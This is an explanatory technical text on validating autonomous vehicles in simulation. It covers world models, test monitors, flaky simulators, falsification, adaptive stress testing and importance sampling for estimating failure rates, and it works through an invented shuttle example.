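Sifakis and Harel require a good simulation to have realism, semantic awareness and an adjustable level of detail. Realism means that the surroundings look and move as they do in reality. Semantic awareness means that other programs can extract a well-defined description of the situation, with objects, positions, times and rules. Time and space must also be consistent, so that two routes between the same pair of configurations have comparable lengths and travel times. The level of detail must be adjustable because a coarse model is enough to check whether the shuttle can keep to its timetable, while a braking test needs a fine model of tyres and road surface.

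Realism and semantic awareness are hard to combine. Many industrial simulators use game engines, which produce realistic images but have no built-in representation of facts such as who has priority at a crossing, so a monitor cannot check a priority rule from the images alone. A purely semantic description is less realistic because it keeps only the facts needed to state the rules. For the rule "stop at the stop sign", it would leave out rain, which can determine whether the shuttle manages to stop.

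The usual compromise is to keep a symbolic model of the street and generate the sensor signals from it. The monitor reads the model, and the shuttle receives the signals. This works as long as the signals match the model. If the model contains a pedestrian whom the images don't show, the shuttle will fail the test because it can't detect the pedestrian.

### Traffic that replays and traffic that reacts

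The easiest way to get realistic traffic is to record it. A replayed log reproduces real movements without a model of how people drive, but its actors cannot respond to the vehicle under test. If the shuttle brakes earlier than the vehicle that made the recording, the car behind will drive into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Replay can also hide problems. A pedestrian who waited for the original vehicle will still wait when the shuttle slows down, whereas a real person might take this as a signal to cross.

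Reactive actors follow their own programs, either written by hand or learned from data, and adjust to what the shuttle does. The result depends on how well those programs represent people. If every simulated driver is alert and polite, the shuttle can cut in dangerously and never collide.

A simulated crash rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the traffic behaved. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker, gives a collision rate of 6.9% for a driving model called Alpamayo 1.5, of which rear collisions make up 5.3 percentage points. Whether the driving model is to blame for these depends partly on whether the cars behind it could brake.

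Replay seems adequate while the shuttle stays close to the recorded path and timing. A test of braking for pedestrians will nearly always depart from the recording, so it needs reactive actors.

### Producing what the sensors would see

Physics-based sensor models start from a three-dimensional model of a street, built by hand or generated by a program. They calculate the light that reaches the camera and the echoes that return to the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The developer knows the identity and position of every object and can place a new one, such as a van, anywhere. However, building the street is laborious, and the result looks artificial because both the street and the sensor model are approximations.

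Neural reconstruction fits a three-dimensional representation to recordings of a real street, then renders views that the camera never took. These views look very realistic near the recorded route, but further away they become blurred, with ghost images, gaps and pieces of scenery floating in the air. To judge whether such defects matter, *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) runs the same object detectors on real images and the matching rendered ones and compares the results. This is a better check than asking people whether the pictures look good, because a detector may depend on details that people ignore.

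Generative world models go further and generate new scenes. They are neural networks, trained on large amounts of video, that predict what the sensors will record next, given the vehicle's actions. In February 2026, Waymo announced one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers control it through the vehicle's driving actions, the layout of the road and traffic, or written instructions about conditions such as weather and time of day. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant, none of which its fleet could record in useful numbers. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

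Waymo describes the results as highly realistic, but the announcement supports this with demonstrations and gives no accuracy figures. It does not report how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar from the same street, or whether Waymo's driving software makes the same decisions with both. The clips show that the model can generate rare events, but not how Waymo's cars would handle them.

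NVIDIA has published more about OmniDreams, which it trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. The driving model sends its planned path to a simulation program, AlpaSim, which updates the positions of all the vehicles and pedestrians. AlpaSim then draws a simple picture of the new situation, with lines for lanes and boxes for road users. OmniDreams uses this picture, a text description of the conditions and a memory of earlier frames to generate photorealistic video frames for the driving model. Because the boxes give a monitor exact positions, this arrangement keeps much of the semantic awareness that a video-only model would lose.

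In the report, an existing vehicle detector scored 0.400 on video from the final version of OmniDreams, compared with 0.378 for an earlier version that was too slow for interactive use. These scores show which version is better, but judging how good either is would require the detector's score on the corresponding real video. Quality also declines during a run. For the best version, a measure of difference from real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five.

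Timing is a less obvious limitation. The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, or 0.53 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. AlpaSim keeps the vehicle and the traffic on their planned paths until the next batch, so if a pedestrian begins to cross at the start of a batch, the vehicle cannot respond until the batch ends. At 10 m/s, the invented shuttle would travel about 5.3 m in that time, which would increase its stopping distance from 15 m to just over 20 m. The single-camera version uses batches half as long, and NVIDIA hopes eventually to generate one frame at a time. For now, a developer who wants to measure stopping distances should use a simpler simulator.

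Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, trace another, more general problem with world models to their training data. The data consists mostly of recordings of human drivers, so it contains few of the actions that human drivers avoid. A driving system under test may well take such actions, and the model's prediction is then an unchecked extrapolation. If the shuttle swerved onto the pavement, for example, a world model might show pedestrians calmly walking on because its training videos contained nothing similar.

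Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with the better image quality was worse at following the commanded actions. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they are enough to show that good pictures do not guarantee a good simulation. The paper proposes five levels of evidence:

- The images look plausible.
- Different actions lead to suitably different outcomes.
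- The developer has declared the conditions and duration for which the model is valid, and the model rejects inputs outside them.
- Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the vehicle's.
- Simulated results agree with real ones within the declared conditions.

Some developers have begun to supply this last kind of evidence. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of Xiaomi's driving model ranked in the same order in its world model as in real-vehicle tests, both for hazardous lane changes and for late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because the two scales run in opposite directions. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own result and covers only six related models and two hazards. *X-World 1.6* (2026) says that road testers noticed qualitative improvements after training in its world model, but gives no road-test figures.

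The methods can also be combined. NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams to clean up the blurred and ghosted images that reconstruction produces away from the recorded route. The developer of the invented shuttle could reconstruct the real crossing, repair the images this way, and use a physics-based model to measure braking. World models seem most useful for finding situations the engineers had not thought of, which the engineers can then rebuild in a simulator they understand better.

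### How much of the vehicle is real

A simulated test can include parts of the real system. Engineers use four standard labels, and the table applies them to the invented shuttle.

| Type of test | What is real | What is simulated | A fault it could reveal in the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing; the driving logic is itself a model | Everything | The braking rule starts too late |
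| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Computer hardware, vehicle and street | A programming error discards a detected pedestrian |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Physical hardware, such as the control computer | The inputs to the hardware and the surroundings | The computer takes longer than half a second to respond |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole vehicle, usually on a test track | Some or all of the surroundings | The brakes respond more slowly than the model assumed |

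Developers normally start at the top, where tests are cheap and thousands can run in parallel, and move down as the design stabilizes. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing is particularly suitable for the crossing, because the shuttle can brake on a real road for a simulated pedestrian.

Labels such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" are imprecise. In one vehicle-in-the-loop test the cameras might film a dummy on the track, and in another the computer might receive synthetic images while the cameras are switched off. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore describe a test by six parts, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other actors, the sensing, the estimate of the vehicle's own position, the steering and brakes, and the control computer with its software. If developers report which parts were real and which were simulated, readers can tell what the test could and could not have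 found.

Recorded camera images come from reality, but playing them back is not a new physical test. Testing real hardware can also give a false sense of security, because results from a model car with real cameras and motors do not automatically apply to a full-size vehicle.

### Where scenarios come from and how engineers write them down

Scenarios come from four main sources. Experts can list dangerous situations, but they leave out whatever they fail to imagine, as Waymo discovered with vehicles pulling out of parking spaces. Crash reports describe real accidents, but mostly those of human drivers, and they seldom record positions to the metre. Driving logs have that precision, but most of the driving they record is uneventful. Finally, a program can generate any number of variations from a set of parameter ranges. It covers the chosen ranges evenly but may produce situations that could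 never occur.

Good test collections combine these sources. For the shuttle, an expert could suggest a scenario in which a van hides a pedestrian. Testers could confirm from crash reports that this happens, take typical walking speeds from logs, and then use a program to vary the details.

OpenSCENARIO is a standard format for describing such situations to driving simulators. A file sets out the actors, their starting positions and the events that trigger their actions. Put into words, a file for the invented shuttle might read: "A van is parked 3 m before the crossing. A woman stands behind it. When the shuttle is 12 m from the crossing, she walks into the road at 1.5 m/s."

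Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, so an engineer can describe a family of situations in one program. Here, the program might place the van anywhere from 2 to 10 m before the crossing, draw the woman's speed from between 1 and 2 m/s, and require that the van hide her from the shuttle at the start. Each run then uses new values that satisfy the requirement.

The exact version is better for reproducing a known failure, and the probabilistic one is better for looking for new failures. Neither measures how often a situation occurs in traffic. If the program samples speeds uniformly between 1 and 2 m/s, the percentage of failed runs depends on that choice and is not an accident rate.

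### How a test monitor decides

A requirement usually covers every pedestrian or every junction, but a run contains only particular ones, so Sifakis and Harel describe monitoring in two steps. The monitor first replaces the requirement with one copy for each relevant object in the run. It then converts each copy into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur.

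For example, one rule could be that once the shuttle has stopped for a pedestrian on the crossing, it must stay stopped until she has left. The automaton for this rule needs three states. It starts in "driving" and moves to "waiting" when the shuttle stops with the pedestrian on the crossing. If she leaves, the automaton returns to "driving". If the shuttle moves while she is still there, the automaton enters "violated" and stays in that state, and the run fails.

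Rules of this type require that something bad never happens. Others require that something good happens within a time limit, such as the shuttle getting past the crossing within a minute. A set of tests needs both kinds, because a shuttle that never leaves the depot would satisfy every rule about pedestrians.

A plain pass or fail discards useful information, because a pedestrian who was missed by 5 cm and one who was missed by 5 m both count as a pass. Signal temporal logic avoids this. It is a version of temporal logic for quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance, and it gives each run a robustness score. Let *d*(*t*) be the distance in metres between the shuttle and the pedestrian at time *t*. The rule "always keep at least 1 m from the pedestrian" has the score

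*ρ* = min over *t* of (*d*(*t*) − 1)

If the smallest distance during the run is 1.4 m, the score is +0.4, and if it is 0.7 m, the score is −0.3. A positive score means the run satisfied the rule, and a negative score means the run broke it.

More complicated rules follow the same pattern. For "always", the score is the lowest value in the period, and for "at some time", it is the highest. If two conditions must both hold, the score is the lower of their scores. If at least one must hold, the score is the higher. "Not" reverses the sign. A search program can then look for scenarios with lower and lower scores, even before it has found a failure.

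The score measures how far a run is from breaking the rule, not how dangerous it is. Passing 0.7 m from a pedestrian scores −0.3 whether the shuttle is moving at walking pace or at 10 m/s. Combined rules can also give the less serious failure a lower score. A run that keeps 1.4 m from the pedestrian but stops 5 m short of its destination scores +0.4 and −5 on the two rules, so its combined score is −5. Another run reaches the destination but comes within 0.7 m of the pedestrian, and its combined score is −0.3. A search for the lowest score would treat the run that stopped short as the worse failure. Engineers therefore have to rescale the parts or score them separately, and for safety rules separate scores are usually easier to interpret.

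### When nobody can state the correct answer

Many scenes have no single correct plan. The shuttle may pass a van with 1.2 m or 1.5 m of clearance, and nobody can say exactly which is right. Metamorphic testing doesn't need a single correct plan because it compares two related runs. If the shuttle stops for a pedestrian in one run, it should also stop in a second run where only the colour of the pedestrian's coat has changed. If it stops for a red coat but drives on for a grey one, the tester has found a fault without specifying the ideal braking curve.

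*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared a driving planner's output on real camera frames with its output on the same frames as the simulation would produce them. Since the scene was the same, the plan should have stayed nearly the same. The planned position four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 m, and the decision to go or stop matched on 99.0% of frames.

That is a good result for the images, though the remaining 1% could matter. For a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second, evenly spread disagreements would occur about once every ten seconds. They could do more harm if they clustered around pedestrians. The comparison also cannot detect a mistake that the planner makes with both sets of images.

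Sifakis and Harel also suggest using metamorphic relations to save work. If a group of scenarios should all lead to the same verdict, testing one of them could cover the group. This is reasonable where engineers can prove the relation, for instance because a braking rule does not use the colour of a pedestrian's coat. With a neural network the relation is in doubt, so engineers have to run at least a sample from each group.

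### Signs that the test itself is wrong

The simplest metamorphic test is to run the same scenario twice. Many simulators deliberately include randomness, such as in how other drivers behave, and testers can repeat it by fixing the random seed. If the results still vary, the variation is unintended and may come from rounding errors or from parallel tasks finishing in a different order each time. Software engineers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed.

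In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how often simulated tests change between pass and fail when repeated. They combined two widely used simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, with several driving systems to make five test set-ups. They generated 1,000 random tests for four of the set-ups and 100 for the slowest, and ran every test ten times. For the least consistent requirement in each set-up, the share of tests with changing results was 1%, 6%, 16%, 40% and 74%. The 1% came from a simple lane-keeping exercise on an empty road. In one of the other tests, the car hit a bicycle in one run and avoided it in the next.

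Deleting flaky tests could remove real failures. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared beneath the car. In the others, the car's control became unstable, or small differences in timing led to different but believable outcomes.

Rerunning tests also revealed more failures. In one CARLA set-up, random testing found 203 tests that broke the lane-keeping requirement when each test ran once, and 611 when each ran ten times and the worst result counted. Ten times as many simulations should find more failures in any unstable system, so the comparison is of little use for judging which method is more efficient. It does show that a single pass is weak evidence. If a scenario fails in one run out of ten on average, one run will miss the failure 90% of the time, and ten independent runs will all miss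 it 35% of the time.

More recent results suggest that the problem persists. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each, and the outcomes of 96 (43.6%) varied between runs. Any change in the number of violations counted, even if the scenario failed every time. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios changed. The two figures are not directly comparable because the driving systems and scenarios were different, and MetaDrive's scenarios had no pedestrians.

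Osikowicz and colleagues also compared the runs step by step. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three observations. This suggests that the cause lies in how the simulator sets up a scene, so much of the problem may be fixable. Collisions between vehicles were among the least repeatable results, and the version of CARLA they used has a known fault in its collision check. These findings also qualify the contrast that Oefinger and colleagues draw between untested world models and trusted conventional simulators, because a simulator built on equations written by engineers can also give inconsistent results.

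One partial remedy is to run each scenario many times and report the proportion of failures instead of a single verdict. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and trusting results more when the two agree, although both simulators may share a fault. Developers can also test one part of the driving system in isolation. The tool DeFT records the messages between a system's modules during a full simulation, then reruns only the planning module on the reconstructed inputs. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *DeFT* that these smaller tests reproduced the same 658 collision failures every time. This makes debugging much easier, but the test is no longer closed-loop, so an engineer who changes the planner must rerun the full simulation to see whether the change worked.

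Impossible behaviour by the other actors is another sign of a faulty test. If a simulated pedestrian goes from standing still to 5 m/s in one time step of 0.05 seconds, her acceleration is 100 m/s², about ten times that of a falling object. Testers cannot judge the shuttle's quality from its failure to avoid her. They can catch such cases with a separate monitor that checks the actors against limits on speed, acceleration and overlap between solid objects. Runs that break these limits need repair and should not count as passes or failures.

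False passes are harder to notice because nobody investigates a success. The requirement "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, the shuttle must stop" is vacuously true in every run where no pedestrian reaches the crossing. A mistyped trigger distance could keep the pedestrian behind the van in 10,000 runs, and the report would show 10,000 passes. Robustness scores don't solve this, because the rule is equivalent to "either no pedestrian is on the crossing or the shuttle stops", and its score is the higher of the scores for those two conditions. A pedestrian who stays far away can make it comfortably positive.

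The monitor should therefore count how often each rule's condition arose, and report a run as "not tested" if it never did. The developer can also disable the shuttle's brakes in the simulation and rerun the whole collection to find any tests that still pass, since those were not testing the brakes.

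## Finding failures in simulation and estimating how often they occur

Once the hypothetical shuttle has a simulator and a monitor, its developer can ask whether the shuttle could ever hit a pedestrian, which collisions are most likely, and how often collisions will occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats these as separate tasks. People often confuse them because each involves running many simulations and studying the failures, but the results support different claims.

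In these tasks, a disturbance is anything in a run that the shuttle does not control, such as when a woman steps off the kerb or the error in a distance measurement. A disturbance model gives the probability of each combination of disturbances. According to Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, testers can build this model from expert knowledge or recorded data.

| Task | What the developer may claim | What remains open |
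|---|---|---|
| Find any failure (falsification) | The simulated shuttle can fail in this way | How likely the failure is, or, if the search found none, whether one exists |
| Find the likeliest failure | Under the disturbance model, this is the most probable failure that the search found | The total failure rate |
| Estimate the failure rate | Under the disturbance model, the simulated shuttle fails about this often, within a stated margin | Whether the disturbance model is right |

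All three claims also depend on the accuracy of the simulator.

The total failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. Suppose the most likely failure has a probability of 1 in 10 million per crossing, and 1,000 other failures each have a probability of 1 in 100 million. The other failures together occur about once in 100,000 crossings, 100 times as often as the most likely one.

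The methods come from optimisation, path planning, machine learning and statistics. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) brings techniques from several fields into a common framework.

### Searching for any failure

Falsification usually works by minimising the robustness score, which is positive when a run satisfies a rule and negative when it breaks it. Suppose the shuttle must always keep at least 1 m from a pedestrian, and a woman steps out *x* metres ahead and stands still. The shuttle needs 15 m to stop from 10 m/s, so it stops *x* − 15 metres from her and scores *x* − 16. A search that tries 20 m gets +4, then +1 at 17 m. Because the score is falling, the search keeps reducing the distance and finds a violation at 15.5 m, where the score is −0.5.

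With many disturbances, the score can have several low points, and a search that only moves to lower scores may stop at one where the rule still holds. Global optimisation methods reduce this risk. For example, simulated annealing, which the falsification tool S-TaLiRo has used, sometimes accepts a worse score to move to another region. Other methods grow a tree of partial runs towards a failure. These need a measure of the distance between two simulated states, and Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that it is unclear how to measure this when the states mix different kinds of quantity. For example, it is hard to say whether a pedestrian who is 1 m closer makes a bigger difference than one who walks 1 m/s faster.

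This score ignores the shuttle's speed, so a tester who wants to find the worst collisions has to add another measure to it, such as impact speed.

A more serious problem is that a search that is free to choose the disturbances can nearly always find a failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the vehicle's lane at the last moment. For the shuttle, the search could make the pedestrian step out 2 m ahead. Such a run breaks the rule but does not reveal a fault in the shuttle. The tester can restrict the search to situations in which a collision is avoidable, or account for how likely each situation is.

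*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) explains that falsification also tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Five hundred failing runs may therefore all have one cause. That matters little to an engineer who will repair the fault and search again, but it makes the number of failing runs almost meaningless as a measure of safety. A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist, but it is better evidence if the same search, with the same number of runs, quickly finds faults that the tester has planted.

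### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable run that ends in a failure. Let *x*ₜ be the disturbances at step *t* and *s*ₜ the state of the simulation at that step. The search tries to maximise

Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

over the runs that fail. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the run with the highest total is also the most probable one.

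Lee and colleagues treat this as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. The learner is an adversary that controls the disturbances but does not modify the system under test. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial runs. It mostly explores the branches that have scored well so far, but keeps trying neglected ones in case the early results were misleading.

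The answer can depend heavily on the disturbance model. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the invented shuttle in every simulated encounter. In 1 out of 1,000 encounters, she steps out 12 m ahead, which is too close for the shuttle to stop. In 1 out of 10, she steps out 17 m ahead, and the shuttle normally stops with 2 m to spare. But if its network misses her in the first five cycles, the shuttle needs 20 m to stop and hits her. If the network misses her in 10% of cycles, independently, the probability of this second kind of collision is 0.1 × 0.1⁵, or 1 in a million, so the close step-out is 1,000 times as likely.

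Now suppose low sun makes the misses cluster, so that after one miss the probability of another is 80%. The probability of the collision at 17 m becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.004, which is now four times that of the close step-out. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent but let their probabilities depend on the state of the simulation, so the shuttle's developer would have to include the low sun in that state.

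#### The ACAS X collision-avoidance system

The best-known application of adaptive stress testing is to ACAS X, which gives pilots instructions when aircraft come too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace an older system, TCAS, which would issue many more unnecessary alerts as air traffic became denser. Lee and colleagues, who were on the validation team, tested prototypes during development. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, according to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020).

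The search could not observe or set all the variables in the simulator's models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots, so it instead chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators. To try a different continuation from an earlier point, it replayed the same seeds up to that point. This works only if the simulator repeats a run exactly when given the same seeds, which many of the driving simulations described earlier do not do.

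Lee and colleagues tested encounters between two and three aircraft. They passed their findings to the ACAS X development team, which could use them to improve the design and assess its risks. They also ran a differential version of the method, which searches two simulators in parallel for the most likely failure that occurs with the new system but not with the old one. With TCAS as the baseline, this can reveal situations where a replacement is worse, even if it is better overall. A car developer could use the same method to compare each software update with the previous version.

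These searches do not give a rate of near collisions per flight hour, and they cannot replace flying. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the ACAS Xa team ran two major flight tests during development, followed by a nine-month operational evaluation across the United States. Flight tests during development use a few scripted encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely apart, so they cannot include the near collisions that matter most. But they can reveal problems with the design and the methods used to test it. The approach has since been used in teaching. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language, applied algorithms from the Kochenderfer textbook to an encounter between two aircraft.

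### Estimating the failure rate

The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to draw runs at random from the disturbance model and count the failures. Let *x* stand for all the disturbances in one run, *p*(*x*) for their probability, and *f*(*x*) for the outcome, which is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is

μ = Σ *f*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

where the sum covers all possible runs. If a tester draws *n* runs, the estimate has a standard error of √(μ(1 − μ)/*n*). Dividing by μ gives the relative standard error, which for a small μ is about 1/√(*n*μ). A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires *n*μ = 100, which means enough runs to see about 100 failures.

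Suppose that someone steps out dangerously close to the invented shuttle from behind a parked van once in 10,000 crossings. The shuttle hits the person in 10% of these cases and never fails otherwise. The failure rate is then 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per crossing, and the developer needs about 10 million runs to estimate this rate, although nothing dangerous happens in 9,999 out of 10,000 of them.

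Importance sampling avoids most of this waste. The tester draws runs from a different distribution, *q*(*x*), in which dangerous runs are more common, and then corrects for having done so. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

μ = Σ *f*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *q*(*x*)

This is the average of *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over runs drawn from *q*. The tester therefore weights each failure by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), which is small if *q* made that run much more common than it really is. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) uses the same estimator, with a *q* that favours the kinds of failure an adversary has already learned to cause. The formula is valid only if *q*(*x*) is above zero for every possible run that fails.

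Suppose the developer draws the dangerous emergence half the time. Its weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A run contributes 0.0002 to the average with a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and otherwise contributes nothing, so the mean is 0.00001, as it should be. The variance of a single run's contribution is

0.05 × 0.0002² − 0.00001² = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹

which is 19 times the square of the mean. After *n* runs the relative standard error is √(19/*n*), and it reaches 10% at *n* = 1,900. That is about 5,000 times fewer runs than plain sampling needs.

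Testers seldom know in advance which runs are dangerous. Adaptive importance sampling starts with a rough sampling distribution *q*, runs a batch of simulations, and uses the results to improve *q* for the next batch. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2006) applied this method to driver assistance in *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems*. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* later extended it to a complete driving system, including the neural networks for perception and control.

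### When failures also occur elsewhere

The 1,900 runs are enough only if the shuttle never fails outside the case the developer judged dangerous. Suppose the shuttle also fails in 1 out of 50,000 ordinary crossings, perhaps because its network misses a person in plain view against low sun. The true failure rate is then about 0.00003, three times the earlier figure.

About 950 of the developer's 1,900 runs are ordinary crossings, and there is a 98% chance that none of them fails. In that case the developer will report a rate of about 0.00001 with a standard error of about 10%, and nothing in the data will show that the estimate is too low by a factor of three.

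In the remaining 2% of cases, the estimate is far too high. An ordinary crossing has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or almost 2, so a single failure among the ordinary runs raises the estimate to about 0.001, about 35 times the true rate. The method is still unbiased, because the many low estimates and the few very high ones average to the true rate. But the developer has only one estimate, and it will nearly always be too low.

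The developer would now need about 4.4 million runs to reach a relative standard error of 10% with this sampling scheme, compared with about 3.3 million with plain sampling. A badly chosen *q* can therefore be worse than no importance sampling. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues note more generally in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* that importance sampling can fail when *q* does not cover the target distribution well.

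Going further and drawing only dangerous emergences would make *q* zero for every ordinary crossing, so no number of runs could reveal the failures there. If the developer's original assumption were right, this change would reduce the requirement from 1,900 runs to 900.

It would be more honest to report the two kinds of crossing separately. For 950 ordinary runs without a failure, the formula used to find the required road mileage gives 95% confidence that the failure rate in ordinary crossings is below 3/950, or about 1 in 300. That limit is hundreds of times the estimated rate for the dangerous ones. To show that ordinary crossings fail less than once in a million, the developer would need 3 million of them without a failure. Importance sampling therefore saves work only to the extent that the developer has other grounds to believe ordinary crossings are safe, such as a proof about part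 of the system.

The estimate also depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000, which has to come from real streets. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 100 observed emergences, or around a million real crossings. This is still much easier than measuring the failure rate on the road, because people step out far more often than the shuttle hits them. If emergences are twice as common as assumed, the failure rate is also twice as high, and further simulation will not reveal the error.

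### Training traffic to be dangerous

An engineer can choose *q* by hand for a scene with one pedestrian and one van. Traffic is harder because any of a dozen vehicles could do something dangerous at any moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to choose *q* instead. Their simulated vehicles start from a model of ordinary driving based on recorded data, then learn which hostile manoeuvres to make and when.

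Ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty with this task because so little of a typical drive affects whether it ends in a crash. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps of a tenth of a second, of which perhaps 20 matter and the rest mostly add noise to the training. Feng and colleagues remove the steps that are not critical to safety and join the others together, which makes the training data dense with useful information. Michigan Engineering (2023), the news service of the university where much of the work was done, says that this lets test vehicles meet more rare events in less time and makes testing much cheaper.

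Feng and colleagues claim that the faster test is still unbiased. As in the shuttle example, this requires weighting each crash by how much rarer the hostile manoeuvre is in ordinary traffic than in the test. They tested a real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source autopilot, on a highway test track and an urban one. In this vehicle-in-the-loop test, the vehicle drove on real roads but reacted to simulated traffic. They report that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in naturalistic traffic.

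A speed-up of this size is plausible, since importance sampling reduced the testing needed for the invented shuttle by a factor of about 5,000 under favourable assumptions. But "unbiased" here means that the accelerated test would give the same average result as a very long test with the same model of ordinary driving. If real drivers cut in more often than the model's drivers do, both tests will underestimate the crash rate. The speed-up is also limited to crashes that hostile traffic can provoke. For example, the accelerated test would not make a car brake more often for shadows on an empty road.

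Later work has built on the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to create test environments that adapt. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned adversaries can expose failures. It proposes risk fields, which assign a degree of danger to every situation, as guidance that engineers can interpret more easily. These extensions show that researchers find the approach useful, but they do not count as independent replications of the speed-up. Shuo Feng has suggested that the method could also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems. These would need their own models of normal operation, which may be harder to obtain than recordings of traffic.

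### Testing four autopilots at critical moments

Engineers can also calculate where a system is likely to fail instead of searching or sampling. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) focused on the moment when a vehicle switches from caution to going ahead. They tested four open-source autopilots (Apollo, Autoware, and the ones supplied for the simulators CARLA and LGSVL) in four situations: merging onto a main road, changing lanes, crossing a main road from behind a yield sign, and crossing at traffic lights.

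Each test had to be fair, meaning that a safe course of action existed. To ensure this, Li and colleagues worked out each vehicle's stopping distance from a given speed, the time it takes to cover a given distance while accelerating, and the speed it then reaches.

In one merging test, for example, Apollo approaches the main road at 10 m/s. The test begins 17.3 m before the merging point, which is Apollo's stopping distance and therefore the last point at which it can still stop and wait. If it accelerates instead, it arrives after about 1.6 seconds. A car on the main road, travelling at the limit of 80 km/h, covers about 36 m in that time and needs another 59.5 m to stop. Apollo can therefore merge safely if that car is at least 95.1 m away and there is enough room to brake behind the vehicle ahead. Li and colleagues varied the distances to both vehicles between 0 and 320 m, first in steps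 of 40 m, then in smaller steps wherever an autopilot's behaviour changed from waiting to going.

Defects appeared in 3,962 of 14,506 tests (27.3%). They included collisions, traffic violations, software failures, and vehicles that got stuck halfway through a lane change and blocked the road.

| Tests with defects, out of all tests | Merging | Lane change | Yield sign | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
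| Apollo | 8 of 1,002 | 894 of 2,688 | 500 of 903 | 17 of 61 |
| Autoware | 176 of 979 | 0 of 381 | 329 of 849 | 10 of 60 |
| CARLA's autopilot | 102 of 1,137 | 209 of 1,191 | 432 of 910 | 0 of 56 |
| LGSVL's autopilot | 495 of 1,569 | 179 of 1,707 | 558 of 960 | 53 of 53 |

The zero defect counts overstate how well the autopilots drove. Autoware had no lane-changing defects because it never changed lanes, even when there was plenty of room. CARLA's autopilot passed the traffic-light tests partly because it did not cross at higher speeds. LGSVL's autopilot made the opposite mistake, and when it waited at a yield sign, it did so inside the junction.

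Some failures occurred only in a very narrow range of conditions. Starting from rest at the merging point, Apollo waited safely when the approaching car was 85 m away and merged safely when the car was 95 m away. When the car was 90 m away and the road ahead was clear for at least 90 m, Apollo hesitated and then drove into the side of the passing car. Li and colleagues argue that random simulation would seldom produce such precise combinations of positions and speeds.

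Li and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and added more tests wherever behaviour changed, so the 27.3% is not a crash rate and the percentages are a poor basis for ranking the autopilots. The autopilots received the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so the failures lie in decision-making, and the tests did not assess perception. To get repeatable results, Li and colleagues also changed how Autoware schedules its modules and switched off an option that lets Apollo run tasks in parallel, so the normal versions could behave somewhat differently.

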